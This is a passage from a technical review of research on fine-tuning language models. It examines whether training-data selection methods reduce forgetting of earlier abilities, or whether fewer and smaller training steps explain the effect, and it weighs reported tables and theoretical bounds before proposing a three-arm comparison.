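Three of the four benchmarks offer fixed answer options, a format in which Joshi and colleagues saw much smaller losses than on tests of free writing. Zhang and colleagues did not test these models for refusals, answer length, use of requested formats or performance in other languages. Thede and colleagues found some of the largest changes in these areas after legal and medical training. The 43% to 70% therefore covers a fairly narrow range of knowledge and reasoning, and there is no particular reason to expect the same percentage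 for other capabilities.

### Mathematics training

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematics questions made by varying questions from the training sets of GSM8K and another benchmark, MATH. GSM8K became the target test, and HumanEval replaced it among the general tests. They left out Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 86.20 on GSM8K and had little room to improve.

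| Model | Training data | General average | Loss avoided | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | None (base model) | 43.03 | | 27.90 |
| | All | 35.55 | 0% | 65.93 |
| | 10%, LESS | 40.86 | 71% | 63.63 |
| | 10%, FisherSFT | 41.16 | 75% | 61.46 |
| | 10%, SPICE | 41.17 | 75% | 62.55 |
| Gemma3-4B | None (base model) | 47.01 | | 36.69 |
| | All | 41.06 | 0% | 67.83 |
| | 10%, LESS | 43.54 | 42% | 65.23 |
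| | 10%, FisherSFT | 44.36 | 55% | 64.09 |
| | 10%, SPICE | 44.55 | 59% | 64.85 |

The pattern is the same on GSM8K, with less forgetting in every run and a target score 2.3 to 4.5 points below full training. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so even the smallest drop is about 30 problems, and the drops are harder to attribute to chance than those on HumanEval.

The high percentages for LLaMA3.2-3B come largely from code. Full training on mathematics cut its HumanEval score nearly in half, from 28.16 to 15.27, while training on any of the three selected subsets left it between 26.27 and 27.48. On the other three benchmarks, selection avoided 60% to 63% of the decline caused by full training. LESS had the best target score in all five combinations of model and dataset, but after mathematics training it had the lowest general average of the three selectors on both models.

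### A tenth of the data was also a tenth of the training

Zhang and colleagues trained on code for three epochs with 64 examples per batch, and on mathematics for two epochs with 128 per batch. They don't report the number of updates, but these settings imply about 5,160 for the full code data and 520 for a tenth of it, and about 6,160 and 620 for mathematics. Deb and colleagues treat the number of examples as what determines how much compute fine-tuning takes, so reducing updates is part of FisherSFT's purpose. As a test of what prevents forgetting, though, the comparison changes both which examples the model trains on and how long it trains.

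Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selectors with less target data "operate in a preservation-favorable setting" because less training changes the model less. With a tenth of the updates, the LESS run on LLaMA3.2-3B produced 88% of the HumanEval gain and 41% of the loss in general capabilities. If early updates generally bring more gain than damage, a random tenth of Magicoder could have given a similar result.

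The experiments did not include a model trained on a random tenth of the target data. The comparison with replay methods has a row labelled "Random", but those models were trained on all of the target data plus 15,000 random examples from a synthetic instruction dataset. Their general average on LLaMA3.2-3B was 37.80, only slightly above the 37.47 from ordinary full training. A reader who mistook this row for a random coreset would conclude that random selection preserves almost none of the general capability lost in full training, and that the benefit of coresets comes entirely from the selection methods.

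Two other runs show that forgetting can be reduced without selecting examples. For use in NADS, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3.2-3B on all the code data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out code. It scored 45.50 on HumanEval, slightly more than the model trained to the end, and its general average works out at 38.67. Stopping early avoided about 22% of the drop in the general average, although this run and the full run may have used different learning rates. LoRA on all the data avoided 28% of the drop on LLaMA3.2-3B, 53% on Gemma and 46% on Qwen, but lost 3.2 to 5.5 points on HumanEval. LESS and SPICE did better than LoRA on both measures in all three models, though only barely on Qwen's general average.

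Zhang and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for every method between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and reported the best results, without saying which score they used to choose them. They list the chosen rates for NADS but not for the selectors or for full training. Because the range is fiftyfold, a lower rate could account for some of the retention, or a higher one could have reduced it.

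The validation data were 1,000 examples held out from each target dataset. The paper does not specify which target examples LESS used as its validation set; FisherSFT and SPICE do not need one. None of the three selectors was given data for the model's old abilities, so any protection the subsets gave those abilities was a by-product.

### Random halves as a control

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did train on random subsets in *Learn More, Forget Less*, though with half the data instead of a tenth. They fine-tuned three chat models on medical, legal and financial questions. Their selector, GrADS, trains on the whole pool for one epoch and records the size of the gradient each example produces in the model's input and output layers. It then keeps the examples whose gradient size is most common in the pool, which tends to exclude the trivial and the very confusing ones.

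On legal questions, Qwen1.5-7B started with a score of 9.07 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers. It reached 16.09 with all the data, 15.86 with a random half, 19.47 with the half that LESS picked and 20.27 with GrADS. The random half gave 97% of the full gain, so much of the pool was redundant by this measure, and both selection methods beat the full pool. Selection did better here than on Magicoder, but a model can raise its BLEU score by learning the wording of the reference answers, whereas a program has to run. Liu and colleagues also tested general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and safety, and report that GrADS substantially reduced forgetting.

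Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, give figures for side effects with random subsets included. "Repair" here means training a model out of a bad habit, in this case toxic language. They used four older models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion weights and five training methods, and compared the full repair data with halves chosen at random or by a selector. Besides toxicity they measured only perplexity, on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and on passages whose last word depends on the wider context (LAMBADA). These are the LAMBADA results for three of the models when Li and Wang simply continued training them on non-toxic text:

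| Repair data | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.84 | 24.87 | 20.48 |
| All | 44.27 | 43.32 | 31.07 |
| Random half | 38.51 | 38.87 | 27.90 |
| Half covering the pool evenly (k-center) | 37.44 | 37.70 | 27.84 |
| Half with the largest gradients (GraNd) | 38.75 | 39.03 | 26.73 |
| Half spread over levels of difficulty (CCS) | 37.73 | 38.63 | 27.43 |
| Half at the edges of clusters (SAPS) | 37.78 | 39.38 | 27.47 |

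Training on a random half of the data avoided 37% of the rise in perplexity (lower is better) on GPT-2 XL, 24% on GPT-Neo and 30% on Pythia. The best selector, which was not the same for all three models, avoided 44%, 30% and 41%. Random choice therefore gave roughly three-quarters or more of the best selector's benefit. Most of the reduction seems to have come from training on less data, since the random-half runs took only 54% to 64% as long as the full ones.

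Selection made a larger difference to the repair, at least on GPT-2 XL. Toxicity fell from 44.78% to 26.92% with a random half of the data, to 10.79% with k-center, and to 12.83% with all the data. But Li and Wang measured toxicity on 50 prompts, and the standard deviations across seeds range from about 5 to 15 points in this group. On Pythia, the random half had the lowest toxicity, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

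With direct preference optimization, another of the five methods, a subset can seem to protect other capabilities because the model has learned little. Training GPT-2 XL on all the preference pairs raised LAMBADA perplexity to 44.78, though this varied greatly between seeds, and lowered toxicity to 27.02%. Training on any of the half-size subsets kept perplexity within a point of the base model's, but lowered toxicity only to between 36% and 41%, from an original 44.78%.

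Changing the loss preserved the models' general language modelling better than halving the repair data did. Li and Wang trained on all the repair data but added a KL penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on other text. LAMBADA perplexity rose only to 34.52 on GPT-2 XL, 29.62 on GPT-Neo and 22.79 on Pythia, which is lower for each model than with any half-sized subset trained without the penalty. Average toxicity was within about two points of the result from training on all the data without the penalty.

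Li and Wang concede that perplexity is an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks. A model can lose the ability to follow a format or write a program while still predicting Wikipedia text as well as before. Their study provides better evidence about the value of a random control than about how much ability a coreset preserves.

### Selection over several stages

Developers often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and a selector that does well at one stage could leave the model worse off over the whole sequence. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe training a model of about 8 billion weights on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety in turn. At each stage the selector keeps 25% of the data. They report these averages over three seeds:

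| Selector | Score on the current stage | Forgetting | Concentration of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 4.8 | 0.31 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| Largest gradients | 62.4 | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| Highest quality rating | 61.1 | 7.5 | 0.49 |

If these numbers are right, the choice of examples can double forgetting even when the number of examples is fixed, and the selectors that give the best results on the current stage cause the most forgetting. Concentration is the share of the variation in the chosen examples' gradients that lies along a single direction. Yang and colleagues argue that training on a highly concentrated selection keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, regardless of the effect on other tasks.

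Forgetting here is the average drop from the best score a model reached on each earlier stage, so a model can forget and still score above the base model. For example, a model that goes from 30 to 60 in mathematics during the second stage and ends at 50 has forgotten 10 points but is still 20 above its starting score. There is also no run on the full data, so the figures can't show whether selecting a quarter of it reduced forgetting.

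A more basic problem is that it is unclear whether anyone trained the models. Yang and colleagues don't name the 8-billion-weight model, and they list the first-stage data as "OpenHermes or UltraChat". They attribute the results to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and describe how the "intended implementation" evaluates each stage. This wording could describe a plan or a simulation as well as a finished experiment.

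The reported values of one measure, the "myopia gap", also don't match its definition. The gap is the difference between a selector's rank on the current stage and its rank on a long-term score, divided by the largest possible difference. Selection by quality ranks fifth of seven on both at the 25% budget, so its gap should be zero, but the reported value is 0.36. The paper's proposed selector ranks fourth on the current stage and first in the long term, so its gap should be 0.5, not the reported 0.10. Until someone reproduces the experiment, the figures 4.8, 8.6, 9.4 and 4.3 are better treated as a hypothesis than as measurements.

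The hypothesis is plausible, and for high-loss examples it fits the bound that Prashant and colleagues proved. Li and Wang's results partly test its claim about large gradients. Compared with training on a random half of the repair data, training on the half with the largest gradients left LAMBADA perplexity within 0.3 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, and 1.2 lower on Pythia. Their experiment had only a single stage and a narrow measure of side effects, but it shows no sign of the doubling that Yang and colleagues report.

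## Better examples or merely less training

The models trained on selected tenths of Magicoder may have forgotten less because of which examples were selected, or merely because they trained for a tenth as many steps. Experiments that keep all the data and change only the training settings show how much forgetting a developer can avoid without selecting data.

### All the data at a lower learning rate

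Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks: the 2,674 chemistry questions, 4,046 requests that require calling the right software tool with the right arguments (ToolUse), and 1,501 questions from the American bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates, from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, always training for two epochs and using three seeds. The nine older abilities were code, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, commonsense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training) and refusal of harmful requests.

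They compared three rules for choosing the best setting $s$. The usual rule takes the largest gain on the target. The joint rule and the threshold rule also count forgetting:

$$s_{\text{joint}} = \arg\max_s \big[\Delta_{\text{target}}(s) + \Delta_{\text{prior}}(s)\big]$$

$$s_{\epsilon} = \arg\max_s \Delta_{\text{target}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{prior}}(s) \le \epsilon$$

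The table gives the results in percentage points:

| Task | Largest gain: gain / forgetting | Joint rule: gain / forgetting | Gain if forgetting ≤ 2 | Gain if forgetting ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36.8 / 8.5 | 34.6 / 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

In chemistry, giving up 2.2 points of gain avoided 7.1 points of forgetting. The trade-off was worse on the bar exam. The best setting under the joint rule lowered the model's scores by about 23 points in instruction following and 19 in mathematics, and keeping average forgetting within three points cut the gain by more than two-thirds. A method that trains on the model's own answers gained 18.5 points within the same limit, so factors other than the learning rate and batch size can also affect the trade-off.

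The clearest pair of runs comes from ToolUse, where Joshi and colleagues averaged retention over six benchmarks, three of which appear below. The update counts are calculated from the data and batch sizes.

| Learning rate, batch size | Updates | ToolUse | Instruction following | Code | General knowledge | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 41.24 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 71.76 | 64.97 |
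| $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | 506 | 66.32 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 71.57 | 63.54 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 64 | 126 | 67.35 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 70.48 | 54.26 |

With the lower rate, the model scored 1.03 points lower on ToolUse, a difference of one question out of 97, but retained 9.3 more points elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the target score would have chosen the higher rate and lost 33 points on instruction following.

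The effect also appears in other models. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MMLU questions with a high learning rate and large batches, gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other abilities. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost nothing on other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved much like the smaller one.

These results complicate the idea that a coreset protects other capabilities because it means fewer updates. The gentler ToolUse run took four times as many updates as the harmful one. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of the total distance the weights travelled. By that measure, the distance was only 20% shorter in the gentler run. Joshi and colleagues also used three distance measures to track how far the weights ended up from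 their starting point, and saw no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it.

Forgetting at high learning rates also begins early, and they conclude that fewer epochs would not have prevented it. Training on a coreset at the same high rate would involve similar early steps. But the full Magicoder run was about forty times as long as the harmful ToolUse run, and its length may well have caused more of the damage. "Less training" can therefore mean fewer steps or smaller steps, and the ToolUse evidence favours smaller ones.

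### Why smaller steps help, and when they fall short

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found the same trade-off at lower learning rates in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. In one of their tasks, MedCalc, models learn to calculate a clinical score or dose from a patient's notes, using about 10,000 worked examples. They tested general ability on instruction following, school mathematics and code. Averaged over three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ increased MedCalc accuracy from 53.4% to 55.8% and cut the general score from 69.2% to 38.1%. For Gemma3-4B, both scores were lower at the higher rate.

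Their theory represents fine-tuning as a series of blends. At each step, the model's next-token distribution $q_t$ moves towards the distribution $p$ in the training data:

$$q_{t+1} \propto q_t^{\,1-\lambda}\, p^{\,\lambda}$$

The step size $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower learning rate makes it smaller. Suppose training has to lower the target loss by a fixed amount $\Delta_\star$. Under their assumptions, the loss on old data then rises by at most

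$$k_1 \Delta_\star + k_2 \Delta_\star^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. The first term does not contain $\lambda$, so the bound still allows some forgetting however small the steps are.

In this theory, the safe step size also depends on the data. If $s$ is the average number of hard (low-probability) tokens per example, the largest step that keeps forgetting within a tolerance $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon/\sqrt{s}$, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it. This fits an experiment on classifying shopping results, where training on labels without written reasoning tolerated the higher learning rate much better. A selector that chose examples with fewer hard tokens could therefore allow faster training for the same forgetting, provided the hard tokens were not the part worth learning. Lin and colleagues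 acknowledge that blending only approximates fine-tuning.

The per-step bound from Prashant and colleagues applies to gradient steps directly. With its second-order term written out, it is

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{i+1}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_i) \ \le\ C_1\, \eta_i \sqrt{L_{B_i}} + C_2\, \eta_i^2\, L_{B_i}$$

The proof has three parts:

1. The average old loss cannot rise by more than the largest change in the log-probability of any single old answer.
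2. That change is at most the answer's sensitivity to the weights times the length of the step, plus a curvature term that grows with the length squared. The assumption that inputs, weights and activation functions stay within bounds puts a ceiling on sensitivity and curvature, and these ceilings go into $C_1$ and $C_2$.
3. The length of the step is $\eta_i$ times the length of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the predicted and desired probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that gap to a constant times $\sqrt{L_{B_i}}$.

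Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The first term is twice as large for a batch with a loss of 2.0 as for a batch with a loss of 0.5.

Summing the bound over a whole run helps separate the two explanations for a coreset's protection, better examples and less training. Training for a tenth of the steps leaves a tenth of the terms in the sum. A selector that halves the average loss of the chosen examples reduces the first part of each remaining term by only 29%. By this estimate, the length of the run matters far more than the choice of examples, although the short run keeps the early steps, where the loss is usually highest.

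However, the bound ignores the direction of the gradient, and a selector might help by changing that direction. Prashant and colleagues also run their experiments with a version of Adam, but they derive the bound for plain gradient descent. With Adam, a low loss does not shorten the step in the same way.

The two ToolUse runs give a rough check. If their losses were similar, the first terms would add up to nearly the same amount in both runs, while the second terms would add up to about six times as much in the run with the higher learning rate. That run forgot about seven times as much. A single pair of runs can't establish that the second term caused the difference, but it suggests that counting steps is a poor substitute for measuring their size.

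Prashant and colleagues turned the first term into a training schedule, FINCH, which lowers the learning rate when the loss is high:

$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\bar L_i$ is a running average of recent batch losses, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ is $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The model still trains on every example with the ordinary loss. These are the results for the facts about invented authors:

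| Training | Qwen3-4B: target score | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: target score | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small fixed rate produced only 41% and 55% of the ordinary gain, so the advice from Lin and colleagues does not apply to every task. One likely reason is that invented names and facts consist largely of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas it already assigned high probability to most tokens in MedCalc's worked answers.

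Across the two models and three tasks (the authors, chemistry and instructions in Galician), the general changes totaled −61.9 points with ordinary training and −3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of 93%. Much of the forgetting on these tasks could therefore be avoided while still training on the full data. Some damage remained. On Qwen3-4B, FINCH reduced the drop on a truthfulness test from 13.9 points to 2.6, but the model's stated confidence still became a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

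The 93% probably overstates the schedule's benefit, because Prashant and colleagues chose each ordinary run by its target score alone. The same rule lowered retention by 7.1 points in Joshi and colleagues' chemistry results. A fixed rate between "ordinary" and "small" might have closed part of the gap.

### Do selectors beat chance at the target?

Even if learning rates can account for much of the protection, a selector might still be worth using if it teaches the target task better than a random subset does. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, using methods that score examples with the model itself, including LESS, IFD, highest loss and k-center. They selected from OpenHermes 2.5, which has a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat, which has about 440,000 English conversations after filtering. Nearly all the methods failed to beat random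 selection by a significant margin, even though they had done so on the smaller pools in their original papers. Methods that favoured diversity generally did better than those that favoured quality. Choosing longer examples took little computation and improved results fairly reliably, especially for Llama3-8B.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three multiple-choice tasks about commonsense and everyday situations, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. Choosing examples by five measures of difficulty, including perplexity and the variability of an example's gradients during training, often did no better than choosing them at random. Training on half the data gave almost the same accuracy as training on all of it, whichever selection method was used.

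To measure coverage, they clustered the training examples by the model's internal representations. They then compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares match. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, though part of this may be because larger subsets both cover more and score higher.

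Next they built a selector that takes one example from each cluster. On the three tasks, it usually matched random selection and occasionally beat it. Tülu 3 is a varied instruction mixture, so a small random sample can miss whole kinds of example. The selector beat every other method there at small budgets.

This is not encouraging for retention, since a subset that resembles the pool tends to do as much damage per step as the full pool. So on a uniform pool, the selector that does best on the target may protect old abilities only by shortening the run.

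Selectors have a clearer advantage when most of the pool is irrelevant. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven target tasks from a pool of 5.8 million and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Their RDS+ method represents each example by a weighted average of the model's internal states and picks those most similar to a few examples of the target task. RDS+ averaged 50.5 across the seven tasks, compared with 40.7 for random selection and 41.1 for random selection balanced across sources. With a pool of 200,000, RDS+ scored 46.4 and balanced random selection scored 42.2.

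The gain over random selection varied greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, RDS+ scored 33.9 and random selection 17.4, but on MMLU the scores were 47.5 and 46.9. A random sample of a general mixture contains little school mathematics, and RDS+ can find more of it. It would have less to find in a pool that is already all code or all mathematics. Even with a general mixture, which favours selection, some selectors did badly. IFD averaged 35.8 and choosing the highest perplexity averaged 30.4, both well below random selection.

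Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, separate how a method represents examples from how it picks them. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples for five target tasks, with three seeds each. Representing examples by their LESS gradients and picking the best match for each target example in turn often worked best for small subsets. This combination's advantage shrank as the subsets grew, and random subsets then matched or beat many of the methods.

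They also sorted the pool into ten bands by similarity to the target and trained on 500 examples from each. When they measured similarity with LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. Sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings near each other, showed no such pattern. Yet the nearest band by embeddings produced better test scores than the nearest band by gradients on four of the five tasks. A selector can therefore lower the target loss without improving the score the developer wants.

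The Greek reasoning project by Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared all three kinds of training set in one experiment. They rated 62,562 written-out solutions for signs of real reasoning, such as trying an idea and then correcting it. They predicted that a model trained on the best-rated quarter would score more than two points higher than one trained on a random quarter.

| Training rows | How chosen | Approximate updates | Average accuracy |
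|---|---|---|---|
| 62,562 | All | 1,955 | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Highest rated | 488 | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Random | 488 | 69.0 |

The half-point difference is far smaller than the 7.7-point spread they saw between seeds. They estimate that detecting a real difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per condition. The result is also weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because none of their 15 training recipes beat the base model's 77.2 on the Greek test. Since training didn't improve scores on that test, the scores can't show which subset taught the most. Training did make the models reason in Greek, which the accuracy score does not measure.

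### The experiment that would separate the explanations

A fair test needs three arms that share a base model and a target pool:

- The coreset, trained at several learning rates.
- Random subsets of the same size, with the same learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of updates, and a new draw for each seed.
- The full pool, trained at the usual learning rate and at several lower ones, with checkpoints saved along the way.

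Comparing each arm's best target score would repeat the mistake that Joshi and colleagues identified, because the arms would stop at different points on the trade-off between learning and forgetting. The comparison has to hold the target gain fixed. For arm $a$ and a required gain $g$, define

$$R_a(g) = \max\big\{\Delta_{\text{prior}}(r) \ :\ r \text{ is a run in arm } a \text{ with } \Delta_{\text{target}}(r) \ge g\big\}$$

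This is the threshold rule turned round: it fixes the gain and looks for the least forgetting. The coreset's advantage over the full pool then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{coreset}} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{coreset}} - R_{\text{random}})}_{\text{choice of examples}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{smaller training set}}$$

Suppose that, for the same 15-point gain, training on the coreset lowers general ability by 2.0 points, training on a random subset lowers it by 2.3, and training on the full pool lowers it by 5.5 at its usual learning rate and 2.4 at its best one. The coreset would then lose 3.5 points less than the full pool at its usual rate, but only 0.3 of that difference would come from choosing the examples and 0.1 from using fewer of them. The other 3.1 points would come from the learning rate.

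A fourth arm could train the model on the coreset for as many updates as the full pool requires, which would help explain any advantage that survived. If the coreset still protected old abilities, a short run could not be the reason. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because repeating a tenth of the data ten times as often might itself cause harm.

The amount of tuning is manageable. Joshi and colleagues found that a guided search over learning rates needed four settings per task instead of 21. It lost nothing on two of the three tasks, but scored 2.7 points lower on combined gain and retention for the bar exam. The nine older abilities mostly fell together, and tuning on only three of them would save more computation. Of the 84 possible trios, 23 led to the same chemistry settings as the full set, and 12 of those also worked for the other two tasks. The final comparison should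 still cover every protected ability.

Retention averages also vary less between seeds than the Greek accuracy scores. In the ToolUse pair, the retention averages had standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.66 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a one-point difference would take about six runs per arm, according to the formula Kirouane and Petrocheilos used. Matching the arms on target score would add noise, particularly with a test as small as ToolUse's.

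The existing studies each contain part of this design:

| Study | Selected subset | Random subset of equal size | Full data at lower learning rates | Older abilities measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Not reported separately | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and Wang | Yes | Yes | No | Perplexity only |
| Joshi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
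| Lin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prashant and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xia, Yu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nayak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pandia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Yes | Yes | No | Not for these subsets |

None of these papers compares all three arms at an equal target score, though Li and Wang come closest to isolating the choice of examples. Until someone runs the full comparison, a developer who wants to limit forgetting has good reason to try a lower learning rate on all the data first, and a random subset if that takes too much computation. A selector has to beat both to justify the computation needed to score the pool.

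## Selecting target data with other capabilities in view

LESS, FisherSFT and SPICE choose examples without considering the model's existing abilities, but a selector could consider them while still choosing only from the target pool. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) defines the best subset as the one that maximises target gain minus forgetting. Joshi and colleagues used the same joint rule to choose learning rates. Selectors estimate this difference from gradients, probabilities or the model's internal states.

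### Several abilities in one score

To a first approximation, training on an example does not harm an existing ability if the example's gradient is orthogonal to the gradient for that ability. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents OGS, a method that uses a small "navigator" model to look for such examples. The paper reports better medical, legal and financial performance, while scores on general benchmarks such as GSM8K held steady or improved.

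OGS compares each example with a single gradient representing general knowledge. To protect several abilities separately, a selector could estimate each example's effect on each ability and add up the results. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly because the estimates for different abilities have different scales. The paper computed LESS's influence scores for seven tests of code, mathematics, logic, knowledge and instruction following. The influence scores were much higher for MMLU, a knowledge test, than for the logic test, although the pool consisted of code, mathematics and logic problems.

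Suppose influence scores typically vary by 5 between examples on a knowledge test and by 0.5 on an instruction-following test. Example A scores +10 on knowledge and −1 on instructions, and example B scores +4 and +1. Adding the raw scores ranks A above B, by 9 to 5, even though A does unusual harm to instruction following. If each score is first divided by the typical variation on its test, A's scores become +2 and −2, which sum to 0, and B's become +0.8 and +2, which sum to 2.8, so B ranks higher.

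With Llama-3-8B, selecting 10% of the pool by summed influence gave an average score of 44.6, compared with 44.9 for a random 10%. At 15%, the scores were 44.9 and 45.7. LESS's own rule, which takes each example's highest score across tasks, favoured examples that scored highly for MMLU, yet the model did no better on MMLU than with random data. Answer length may partly explain the bias towards MMLU. Among six of the seven tests, those with shorter answers tended to have higher average influence, and MMLU has the shortest answers. However, Dai and colleagues found no clear link between answer length and influence within a single test.

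Dai and colleagues' method, BIDS, first standardises the scores for each validation example $j$, so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then repeatedly adds the training example that most exceeds the current subset's average on any single validation example:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\ \max_j \Big(\tilde A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \tilde A_{kj}\Big)$$

BIDS selects training data using $\tilde A_{ij}$, the standardised influence of training example $i$ on validation example $j$. Models trained on its selections scored 46.0 overall with 10% of the pool and 46.1 with 15%. Training on the 15% subset for four epochs raised the score to 47.1, slightly above the 46.7 from four epochs on the full pool. The BIDS model did better than the full-pool model on instruction following (23.4 against 17.9) but worse on the harder mathematics test (26.9 against 32.3).

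BIDS is meant to teach all five abilities that the seven tests cover, not to prevent their decline, and Dai and colleagues don't report the base model's scores. Because BIDS selects each example only by its largest advantage, it can still pick one that damages another ability. A selector meant to preserve abilities would also need to limit the harm to each one.

### The random control that Magicoder lacked

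Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, put retention directly into the score. Their method, DualSFT, can choose examples, weights to train, or both. The version that only chooses examples works as follows:

1. Train the base model on a random 5% of the data for one epoch.
2. Compute the gradient $v_{\text{new}}$ of the target loss on 1,024 held-out examples.
3. On 2,048 other held-out prompts, measure the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the partly trained model's, giving more weight to predictions about which the base model was confident. Its gradient is $v_{\text{prior}}$. Without the first step, the two models would be identical and this gradient would be zero.
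4. Score each example's gradient $g_n$ by its dot product with $u$, and keep the top 10%:

$$u = \eta\,(v_{\text{new}} + \lambda v_{\text{prior}}) - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, c \odot G$$

5. Go back to the base model and train it on the chosen examples with the ordinary loss.

$G$ is the pool's total gradient, and $c$ estimates how sharply the loss curves along each weight, based on Adam's history. The last term lowers the score of examples whose gradients add to directions where $G$ is already large. By default, $\lambda$ is 0.8.

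They tested the method on Magicoder with the same three models as in the NADS experiments, this time including a random tenth of the data. General ability is the average of two commonsense and science tests, MMLU, and GSM8K. Each cell lists general ability first and HumanEval second.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.89 / 28.66 | 56.80 / 35.37 | 73.29 / 60.98 |
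| All | 45.24 / 44.72 | 50.36 / 58.13 | 67.08 / 75.61 |
| 10%, random | 50.35 / 38.62 | 55.42 / 49.19 | 72.69 / 65.24 |
| 10%, LESS | 48.82 / 42.68 | 53.89 / 57.11 | 70.05 / 72.76 |
| 10%, FisherSFT | 47.87 / 41.46 | 52.66 / 53.46 | 69.23 / 71.54 |
| 10%, SPICE | 48.57 / 42.28 | 54.10 / 56.91 | 69.81 / 72.15 |
| 10%, DualSFT | 50.23 / 44.11 | 56.11 / 56.91 | 72.37 / 74.19 |

The random subset avoided 79% to 90% of the loss in general ability, more than LESS, FisherSFT or SPICE did on any of the models. The protection those three selectors seemed to offer on Magicoder therefore came from using less data, and their choice of examples reduced that protection. However, the models trained on their selections learned more than those trained on the random subset, which produced only 62%, 61% and 29% of the full HumanEval gain on the three models.

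DualSFT kept about as much general ability as random selection, avoiding 85% to 89% of the loss, and produced 90% to 96% of the full HumanEval gain. On MetaMathQA, which Chen and colleagues tried with the two smaller models, DualSFT was within 0.2 points of random selection on general ability and more than five points higher on GSM8K. All the subset runs on a given model and dataset used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so the length of training can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that a selector can improve the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

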